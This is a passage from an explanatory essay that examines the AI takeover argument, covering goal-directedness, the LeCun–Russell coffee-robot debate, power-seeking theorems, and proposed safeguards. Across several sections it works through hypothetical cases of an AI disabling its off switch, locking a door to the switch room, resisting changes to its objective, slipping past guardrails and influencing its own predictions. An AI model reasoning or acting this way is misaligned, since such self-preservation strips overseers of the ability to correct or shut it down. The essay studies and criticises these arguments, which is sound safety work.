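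Human wanting also follows particular patterns. People get hungry and then full, lose interest in projects, and sometimes pity their victims. If we learned that a machine wanted things the way people do, we might expect it to stop in some situations where Deep Blue would carry on. That would help us predict the machine, but only because the wanting would affect its behaviour. Defenders of the functional definition can say that a driver who relents when the man begs was steering towards running him down only until that point. If real wanting never affected what a system did, it couldn't help anyone predict the system.

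### Which features of human goals the argument needs

Human goals usually have several features, and someone who says a machine has a goal may assume without noticing that the machine's goal has all of them. The takeover argument needs only some of these features.

| Feature of human goals | Does the takeover argument need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling | No | A system can get round an obstacle without feeling frustrated by it |
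| Evolved drives | No, if power is useful for its goal | It could then seek power as a means |
| Self-chosen ends | No | A goal that came from people or from training can still conflict with what people want |
| Planning | For the most part | Getting power over people who resist takes steps that nobody taught the system |
| Stability across situations | Yes | The aim has to survive the change from having little power to having a lot |
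| Long horizons | Yes, long enough for power to pay off | Gaining power takes time, and so does using it |
| Absence of limits | In part | A system that can easily get all it needs has less reason to take more |

Critics who argue that machines feel nothing, never evolved or didn't choose their own ends are therefore disputing features that the argument doesn't depend on. They would do better to dispute the other four.

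Planning matters because people will try to stop a takeover, and a fixed set of habits is unlikely to include a response to everything they try. But planning may not always be necessary. Bacteria spread without it, and programs might too if people lost control of how they are copied. That would be more like an epidemic than a contest with an opponent who anticipates our moves.

Many AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them, but they can still have lasting goals. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. A takeover would depend on the system taking up the same aim each time it becomes active. A company could ensure this by giving it the same instructions every morning. If its aim depends on whatever it has just read, it may do harm in one conversation and undo it in the next.

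A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the time horizon matters. Suppose a system runs a factory that makes 10 units a day. It could instead spend 30 days acquiring more machines, making nothing in the meantime, and then make 20 units a day. After H days, where H is at least 30, it would have made 10H units if it had carried on as before, and 20(H − 30) if it had expanded. Expanding is better only if

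20(H − 30) > 10H, which means H > 60

A system that counts only the next 60 days' output has no reason to expand. One that counts a whole year's output does, because it can make 6,700 units by expanding and only 3,650 by carrying on as before. Both systems have the same goal in the ordinary sense, to make as many units as possible, and neither has any feelings about it.

Limits on the goal matter in a similar way. If the goal is to make 500 units as soon as possible, carrying on takes 50 days and expanding takes 55, so the system has no reason to expand. If the goal is 1,000 units, carrying on takes 100 days and expanding takes 80. A limit on the goal therefore helps only if it is low enough. People could also limit the means, for example with a rule against acquiring machines without permission. Such a rule would work at any horizon as long as the system followed it and didn't look for ways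 round it.

Acquiring machines is far from taking over the world, and a real system would have to account for the risk that people would catch it and shut it down. But the calculation shows where critics can attack the argument without a theory of consciousness or life. Boudry denies two of the features the argument needs when he says that a chess program's goal lasts for only one game, while Andreessen doesn't directly deny any of them when he says that AI isn't alive.

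### Useful goals and dangerous goals

If "goal" has a weaker and a stronger sense, the takeover argument might establish that AI systems will have goals in the weaker sense, then draw conclusions that follow only from the stronger one. This mistake is called equivocation, as in the argument that rivers hold money because banks hold money and rivers have banks.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suspects that the argument relies on two different meanings of "goal-directed". One of the main reasons to expect goal-directed AI is that a company could give a system an objective and let it work out what to do, instead of paying a person to do the strategic thinking. Arguments that goal-directed AI is dangerous usually assume something much stronger, *utility maximisation*, which means always taking the action that scores highest on a single measure of how good the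 results will be. A utility maximiser has a reason to control anything that would help it raise the score. Even two maximisers with apparently compatible aims, one that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube, may fight over the energy they both need.

Grace points out that a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many situations without taking every opportunity to do so. She calls such systems *pseudo-agents*, and notes that everything that exists is at best a pseudo-agent, because perfect utility maximisation would take too much computation. She imagines a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, followed by a better one that also controls the windows. A system much further along upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to control the temperature. All of these systems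 have a goal in the functional sense, but only the last kind is a threat.

Her example near the weak end is a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough of these rules, it might tidy a house reliably. But nothing in it searches for ways to tidy the house, so it wouldn't discover a strange new one, and it would have no tendency to turn itself into a better planner.

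She doubts that companies will want the most extreme systems. If the takeover argument is right about how hard utility maximisers are to use safely, they will also cause smaller problems for their buyers long before any catastrophe. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. So the most profitable systems may behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They would make strategic plans and forecast the market, but they wouldn't build technology to manipulate everyone's brains.

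Some people expect weaker systems to become stronger maximisers on their own, because inconsistent preferences are costly. If an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, someone can offer it these swaps indefinitely and charge a small fee for each one. This gives the agent a reason to become consistent. Grace accepts that there is some such pressure, but doubts that it reliably makes agents consistent. Suppose this agent also values oranges as much as bananas, and notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears. It corrects this by valuing oranges as much as pears. Its preferences among apples, bananas and pears haven't changed, so someone can still charge it for the same swaps.

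This is a much better objection than the claim that software can't have goals, because someone can accept the functional definition and still question whether the argument uses it consistently. Showing that a system reliably steers towards an outcome in its normal work doesn't show that it would seize power if doing so served that outcome. Defenders of the argument need a separate reason to expect that it would.

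They can give some reasons, though none settles the matter. Grace herself says that people may not be very far along her range, yet already resemble utility maximisers enough to be alarming. The dangerous point could therefore be well short of the mining empire. She also expects companies to build systems with more agency than is good for society, since other people will bear part of the harm. And companies will want some systems to do things that a collection of reflexes can't, such as research, where the aim is to find routes nobody has written down.

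The takeover argument is about some systems, while an argument from profitability is mainly about typical ones. Most companies might prefer cautious AI while a few build something more ambitious. Defenders of the takeover argument would then have to show that those few could overpower everyone else, including people helped by cautious AI systems. Grace rightly points out that these economic forces have finite strength. Even if they favour goal-directed systems, we can't infer from that how strongly goal-directed the systems will be, or how much goal-directedness is enough for a disaster.

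### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make a similar charge about the word "intelligence". They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first is about general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, while the second holds only for skill at choosing means to ends, which they call instrumental intelligence. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

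A defender of the catastrophe argument could try to use instrumental intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a chess program may be superhuman at finding moves, but it has no information about anything outside the board, so it can't threaten anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game, such as its power supply or its opponent's psychology. They call this changing the *frame*. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a system which can widen its frame in this way should also be able to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

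Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, far more capable than any real one. According to the takeover argument, it could have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider this limit arbitrary.

The line between thoughts the system can have and thoughts it can't looks partly arbitrary. The paper's list of supposedly inaccessible thoughts includes the prediction that world domination would involve suppressing others and might cause suffering, which a system good enough to dominate the world could make. But most of the others are judgements that one thing is better than another, and a system could understand such a judgement without acting on it, just as a burglar may know that his victims will be upset and still rob them.

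Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends the argument by using instrumental intelligence in both premises. He thinks a system that considers bribery or the power supply is just searching more widely for means, which doesn't require a different sort of intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goal. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its present goal. For example, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could consider protecting ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would usually keep the one it has.

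He gives an exception in which a more powerful AI system captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser calculates that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it replaces its goal as a way of pursuing that same goal.

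Häggström says that the reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He is sceptical but doesn't rule this out. Even then people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour us. Bostrom considers the possibility that it would require turning matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

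The charge of equivocation has less force if the argument's first premise refers to skill at hacking, strategy and persuasion instead of "intelligence", as it does in the version at the start. The disagreement is then about whether a system could have these skills and keep a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon accept that very capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe. They end by warning that they may be wrong and that the risk deserves investigation. In practice they are closer to Häggström than the titles of their papers suggest.

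The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips was never really its goal, and it must have had a more complicated one, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a system can have a fixed final goal.

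Defining a goal as what a system steers towards can lead to the same circular reasoning. Whenever a system changes course, someone using this definition can say that its real goal was more complicated and included the change. The claim that systems keep their goals is then true by definition, so it can't help predict whether a particular system will keep pursuing paperclips. That prediction requires evidence about the system. Häggström thinks people revise their aims partly because they lack clear insight into what their final goals are, if they have any. A network that has learned from human writing may be just as unclear about its own aims, and could revise them for the worse as easily as for the better.

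## Whether an objective alone produces self-preservation

In September 2019, Yann LeCun posted a link on Facebook to his and Anthony Zador's essay on evolved drives, and other AI researchers argued with him in the comments. They disagreed about whether a machine would protect itself if its builders gave it only a task and no instinct to survive. Arithmetic can partly settle this dispute, unlike those over consciousness and life. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

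A commenter, Elliot Olds, said that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it making money. Stuart Russell then described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell called it "a simple mathematical observation" that the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing the button, although nobody had given the robot hatred or a survival instinct.

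### The coffee robot

Russell's example is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the rewards. In a milder version, the robot can disable its own off switch instead of the person. It gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Disabling the switch costs c, perhaps because it takes time. The expected rewards are

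leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

disable the switch first: 1 − c

Disabling the switch is better whenever c is below 0.1. If c is 0.02, the robot's expected value is 0.98 if it disables the switch and 0.9 if it leaves it alone. Nothing in the calculation represents fear or a wish to live. More generally, if the chance of shutdown is q and the task is worth V, disabling the switch is better when c is less than q × V. Russell said the robot would press its button however small the chance of shutdown, which is true only if c is zero. If c is 0.02 and the chance of shutdown is 1%, the robot does better to leave the switch alone.

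LeCun and Zador made several replies, which amount to changes in the example. The table keeps c at 0.02.

| Change to the example | Expected reward if it leaves the switch | Expected reward if it disables the switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disable |
| A 5% chance that people retaliate and stop the robot | 0.90 | 0.93 | Disable |
| A 20% chance that people retaliate and stop the robot | 0.90 | 0.78 | Leave |
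| A penalty of 1 for disabling the switch | 0.90 | −0.02 | Leave |
| The coffee has already arrived | 0 | −0.02 | Leave |
| One coffee a day for 30 days, with a 10% chance of permanent shutdown before each | 8.6 | 29.98 | Disable |

Zador questioned whether attacking people is the optimal solution, since they might retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing. Retaliation reverses the result if its probability plus the cost c exceeds 0.1. But people can take only coffee from this robot, so threatening it with anything worse does not deter it further. The threat also works only if people notice what the robot has done and can still stop it.

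Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that we also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. He complained that Zador was changing the problem and then denying the answer to the original one. Zador replied that killing people is a solution in the way that 642 and −638 are a solution to X + Y = 4: it is correct, but nobody would naturally choose it. He has a point about killing, which is rarely the easiest way to stay switched on. But by proposing the forcefield, he concedes that the robot has a reason to resist shutdown.

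LeCun first replied that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has brought the coffee. This is correct, but the problem remains until the coffee arrives, and many useful jobs last longer than one trip. In the thirty-day version, disabling the switch is worth about 21 coffees to the robot.

He also said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. In the one-coffee case, any penalty above 0.08 for disabling the switch is enough to stop the robot from doing so. But a penalty of 1 would not stop the thirty-day robot, whose expected reward from disabling the switch would still be nearly 29 coffees. The penalty also has to cover other ways of avoiding shutdown. Suppose the robot can lock the door to the switch room, which reduces its reward by 0.05. If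 the penalty applies only to tampering with the switch, locking the door gives an expected reward of 0.95, so the robot locks it.

Richard Mallah, another participant, said more generally that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. Designers could instead penalise anything that makes shutdown less likely, but that would penalise fetching the coffee quickly, since a shorter trip gives people less time to intervene. They could also reward the robot for being switched off. With a reward of w for shutdown, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9 + 0.1w, which is more than the 0.98 for disabling it if w is above 0.8. If w is above 1, the robot does better by getting itself switched off than by fetching the coffee. The designers would therefore need to know roughly what the task is worth to the robot.

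### Changing the objective later

LeCun next proposed a way to add new terms to an objective when a machine behaves badly. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable, since people always correct new technologies as problems emerge. He agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be open to revision. But he doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that had a bad objective, was powerful enough to threaten humanity, and could not be modified.

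However, the coffee calculation also applies to changes in the objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will change the robot's objective from coffee to tea before it sets out. The change is as bad as shutdown by the robot's present objective, so preventing it is again worth up to 0.1. Facebook's engineers didn't face this problem because their ranking system had no way to keep them out, but a system that could act on its own computers might have one.

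In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the general principle behind this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. They may be right about what rationality requires, but a program that ranks plans by expected coffee will still rank an easy plan that prevents someone from changing its objective to tea above a plan that allows the change.

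In his last two replies, LeCun accepted that a machine might resist but predicted that it would lose. He argued that even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent person. He also argued that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. In the coffee example, both points would make retaliation more likely to succeed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had been moderating the argument, understood Russell to be worried that defensive machines would have weapons and might also have the wrong objectives. LeCun said they would be more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems.

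Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people can deal with a mismatch between a machine's objective and what they want. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing it, while Russell was not, given the stakes. He too hoped that machines could learn good objectives, but worried that as systems become more powerful, mistakes will do more harm and leave less time for corrections.

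Russell's example refutes the claim that a machine would protect itself only if someone gave it a survival instinct, but it doesn't show that real systems choose their actions this way. LeCun objected that essentially no AI system in 2019 did so, because engineers trained systems in advance and the systems then carried out their tasks without regard to the objective. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) also argues that language models don't behave like maximisers, because they acquired most of their abilities by imitating people. But it adds that newer reasoning models have a second phase of training that rewards correct answers, which may push them back towards the strange strategies of game-playing programs. Experiments are needed to establish how recent systems respond to shutdown.

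The example also doesn't show that taking over the world is the best means to anything. The robot gains at most 0.1 by securing its switch, and the effort of seizing power over everyone would far outweigh that gain. To extend the argument to takeover, someone would have to show that a system's goal could make power worth the effort and the risk of failure.

### How many objectives favour staying on

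*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how general the coffee robot's incentive is by studying which actions in Markov decision processes would be best under most reward functions. Since there are infinitely many reward functions, the paper groups each one with its *permutations*, which assign the same rewards to different states.

Suppose a robot can go to room A, B or C and stay there permanently, or let someone switch it off permanently. The four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the robot maximises its long-run average reward, so it will choose whichever outcome has the 4. Shutdown has the 4 in only six of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 999 rooms instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9% of the possible orders.

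Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an agent could stay permanently in some state other than shutdown, then under at least half the permutations of any reward function, avoiding shutdown is at least as good as accepting it. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small environment with three permanent alternatives. The result also applies to Pac-Man if the rules of movement stay the same but the scoring changes. Dying straight away leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes possible, so under most scoring systems it is better not to die straight away.

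They define the *power* of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions R:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't affect it. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state that lets the agent choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

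Power here means keeping options open, which needn't reduce anyone else's options. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but didn't prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also showed that seeking power isn't always optimal. In one of their examples, going north leaves three final destinations open and going north-east leaves only two, but north-east is the better choice two-thirds of the time because it is the shorter route to the two destinations that both can reach.

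The theorems assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a policy that is optimal for its reward function. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent optimises only its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal and that designers try to choose good reward functions. They say explicitly that their results don't prove superintelligent AI would seek power.

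Turner and Tadepalli relaxed the assumption of optimality. They found that many ways of making decisions are *retargetable*, meaning that someone can redirect them towards different outcomes by changing a setting, and that this is enough to produce a tendency to seek power. For example, suppose a poor planner goes to its best outcome 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four outcomes at random. In the three-quarters of permutations where shutdown isn't the best outcome, the planner ends up shut down only 10% of the time.

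Turner has become more critical of the original theorems. He now thinks that studying optimal policies is a misleading way to think about trained systems, because it treats reward as what a system pursues, which he later argued was a mistake. He also considers it unrealistic to assume that designers who might choose one reward function might equally choose any permutation of it. He still thinks the theorems have interesting implications for systems that plan by ranking outcomes in their own model of the world. The coffee robot is such a system, but the theorems don't establish whether training will produce one.

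### Drawing desires at random

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent the same instrumental goals. Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail.

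He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about its desires. A number D(W) represents how well each possible world W satisfies them. Sia rates an act A by its expected utility:

EU(A) = the sum over all worlds W of D(W) × P(W if Sia does A)

Gallow then draws the desires at random, with no world more likely to be desirable than another. He also assumes that the value of each world is independent of the values of the others. He proves that, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. If Sia's only options are to disable its off switch or leave it alone, it has a 50% chance of preferring each.

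This doesn't contradict Russell, because his robot cares only about coffee and costs. Gallow's worlds include what Sia did as well as what resulted, so Sia might have a strong desire not to touch switches. Gallow thinks this is the right way to model real decisions, because if we ask whether an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of pi would stop to take humanity's resources, we shouldn't rule out in advance that it would rather not interrupt its calculations.

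When there are more than two options, or when one choice leads to another, Gallow does find some biases. Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce a particular world has that world's value, while the value of an act that might produce either of two worlds is an average of theirs. The average is less likely to be extreme, so the uncertain act is less likely to be either the best or the worst of several options.

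Sia's second bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can keep its present desires and choose between a and b, or change its desires, after which it would choose a. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two worlds by its present standards, while changing them leads to a third world. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better two-thirds of the time. This supports the worry about LeCun's proposal to revise objectives later, at least for simple decisions like this one.

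Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, there is only a 20% chance that today's is the one it most desires, so it will probably wait. This resembles what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. He imagines a game in which Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing allows more choices later, Sia is more likely to play than to stay safe. The game is artificial, since in most situations a machine that stays on will have more choices than one that doesn't, but it shows that whether a tendency to keep choices open favours survival depends on the situation as well as on the agent.

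Gallow concludes that these biases give only weak support to Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome, because a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't choose either.

His assumptions don't describe how people build AI systems, and he accepts them only for the sake of argument. He suspects that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do it. This might make self-preservation more common than his model suggests, because customers mostly pay for results. A system that cares about delivering coffee or raising profits, and not much about how it does so, is closer to Russell's robot than to Sia. But developers could also train systems to care a lot about how they get results. The outcome depends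 on the training, so we can't work it out by counting possible desires.

### From useful power to catastrophic power

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even showing that AI systems would seek power isn't enough. He distinguishes three claims:

1. Power would help achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
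3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control in an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad calls the last claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and says the takeover argument needs it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Likewise, a system with several goals might refuse to pursue one of them by harming people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without destroying every competitor.

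Concern for people would work like LeCun's penalty. If the coffee robot put a value of h on not frightening its owner, it would gain by disabling the switch only if c + h was below 0.1. A little concern would be enough to stop it when only one coffee was at stake, but not when far more depended on the task. Whether concern for people keeps a system from disabling its switch therefore depends on how strong that concern is compared with everything else the system could gain.

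Defenders of the takeover argument may reply that training will often give systems the wrong goals. Thorstad accepts that this happens, and gives the example of a system that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he argues that small errors don't lead to catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but be harmless. Errors in a system's goals would support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit only if they made the system care far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

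Thorstad thinks capable language models understand instructions too well for this to be likely. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise a terrible plan when someone described one, but it is weaker evidence about what a system would do over weeks of work towards a goal, when the harmful step might be less obvious.

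One of his three objections to using the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that avoiding shutdown isn't the same as disempowering humanity. A system might stay switched on to help people or save whales, and this would also count as seeking power under the theorems.

In his next objection, Thorstad imagines that the designers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep, that the system can enter but never leave. If the earlier robot had 100 such states in Dreamland and three rooms outside, its highest reward would be in Dreamland under 97% of the permutations. By the same kind of argument, most systems would enter Dreamland, and the problem would be easy to fix. Someone could answer that an intelligent system would see that all these states are much the same. Thorstad finds this plausible, but then we can't learn much from counting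 shutdown as a single state either, since replacing it with a large network might hardly change what the system does.

His last objection, like Belrose and Pope's, is that counting possible goals is weak evidence about which ones training is likely to produce. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With the numbers swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more permutations in which he does something terrible, without making him any more likely to do it.

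These objections succeed against anyone who treats the proportion of permutations as the probability that a real system will resist shutdown. They don't affect the coffee calculation, which starts from a known objective. Thorstad may also be asking for more than the takeover argument requires. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about "a wide range" of agents, whereas Carlsmith's version requires only some of them to seek power. Anyone who relies on this weaker claim still has to explain why training would produce power-seeking agents, and neither the coffee robot example nor the theorems explain that.

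### Designs that remove or limit the objective

Bengio and LeCun have each proposed a design to prevent a machine from reasoning like the coffee robot. In 2025, Bengio and several colleagues described a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. He would also use it to check the actions that other AI systems propose and block any that are too likely to cause serious harm.

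A predictor of this kind could report a 10% chance that someone will switch the coffee robot off. It would have no reason to prevent this, because it isn't trying to get coffee. If people can build a very capable system like this, premise 2 of the takeover argument is false of it. But a user could easily make it part of an agent by writing a program that asks it for the probability of coffee after each possible action, then takes the action with the highest probability. The combined system would disable the switch if that took little enough effort. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on both how people build the predictor and what they connect it to.

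A predictor might also be able to affect what it predicts. Suppose its score is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a 50% chance, the best forecast has an expected score of 0.25. If announcing a forecast of 90% made the event 90% likely, the expected score would fall to 0.09. A system trained to lower its future scores could learn to make such announcements. Training it only on outcomes that are already fixed would not reward it for influencing them.

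LeCun wants to build machines that act. Unlike Andreessen, he is willing to say that a machine has an objective, so he doesn't make the category objection. In his designs, which he calls objective-driven AI, a system uses a model of the world to predict the results of possible plans and chooses the plan that best meets its objective. In 2025, he proposed building such systems so that they could only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails including submission to humans and empathy. Later that year, he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop AI systems based on world models.

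Like Stockfish, these systems would have an objective that engineers could identify. LeCun argued in 2019 that this makes machines easier to control than people, because their builders can change the objective directly. A guardrail can also be a strict limit instead of a penalty. If a system rejects every plan that it predicts will disable the off switch, it doesn't matter whether the plan gains one coffee or a thousand, which avoids the problem with the thirty-day robot.

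A strict limit still depends on the system's predictions. Suppose 1,000 of the plans it considers would disable the switch, and its world model fails to predict this for 1% of them. Ten plans will then get past the guardrail, and the system will choose one of them if it scores better than the safe plans. If the system considers ten times as many plans with no better predictions, about a hundred will get through.

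## Whether goal-directedness can be defined and measured

Defining a goal as an outcome that a system reliably steers towards is useful only if some things have no goals under that definition. A critic could say that a rock has the goal of staying where it is, because it reliably stays there. If even rocks have goals, the premise that some AI systems will pursue goals is true but uninformative.

### Why any behaviour maximises something

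In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximises some *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its twitching maximises a utility function that equals 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The same construction works for a rock and for a chess program, so we can't tell which of them to worry about just by knowing that they maximise some utility function.

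Shah was responding to arguments that rely on results such as a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences among lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, lists its four conditions:

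- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities don't abruptly reverse a preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two it prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average u. Suppose an agent likes coffee best, then tea, then nothing, and is indifferent between a certain cup of tea and a 60% chance of coffee. We can set u at 1 for coffee, 0 for nothing and 0.6 for tea. The theorem implies that the agent will give up the tea for a 70% chance of coffee but not for a 50% chance. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and a scale from 20 to 120 would work just as well.

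This is a strong result about consistency, but it assumes the agent already has preferences, and it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome. Grace's example is an agent with circular preferences among three fruits. These preferences violate transitivity if the outcomes are just fruits, but they may be consistent if the outcomes include how the agent got the fruit, since it might simply like swapping. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, AI Impacts accepts Shah's point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, since the agent might rate that history above all others.

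Defenders of the theorem's relevance can still argue that competition will push AI systems towards goals. Levine suggests that competition may favour agents that are well modelled as maximising an objective, because others can exploit an agent with circular preferences. Testing this forecast about which systems people will end up with would require a definition of goal-directedness that the twitching creature doesn't meet.

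### Agents and devices

One way to exclude the twitching creature is to ask whether ascribing a goal makes its behaviour easier to describe. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea, which comes from Dennett's intentional stance, into a calculation. A *device* hypothesis describes a system by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* hypothesis describes it by a function that it tries to maximise, allowing for mistakes. The observer gives both families of hypotheses the same prior probability and applies Bayes' rule:

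P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

Their informal examples compare describing a system by its goals with describing it by its mechanism. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict its path more easily. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picked moves for AlphaGo, a Go program, could play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

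Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle was heading for one of the balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move could depend only on the previous move and on what was in the next square. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
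|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon counts strongly as goal-directed because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle following a simple rule was unlikely to get there. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then switched to another. The agent description did much better than the device description if it allowed for occasional changes of goal, but worse if it didn't.

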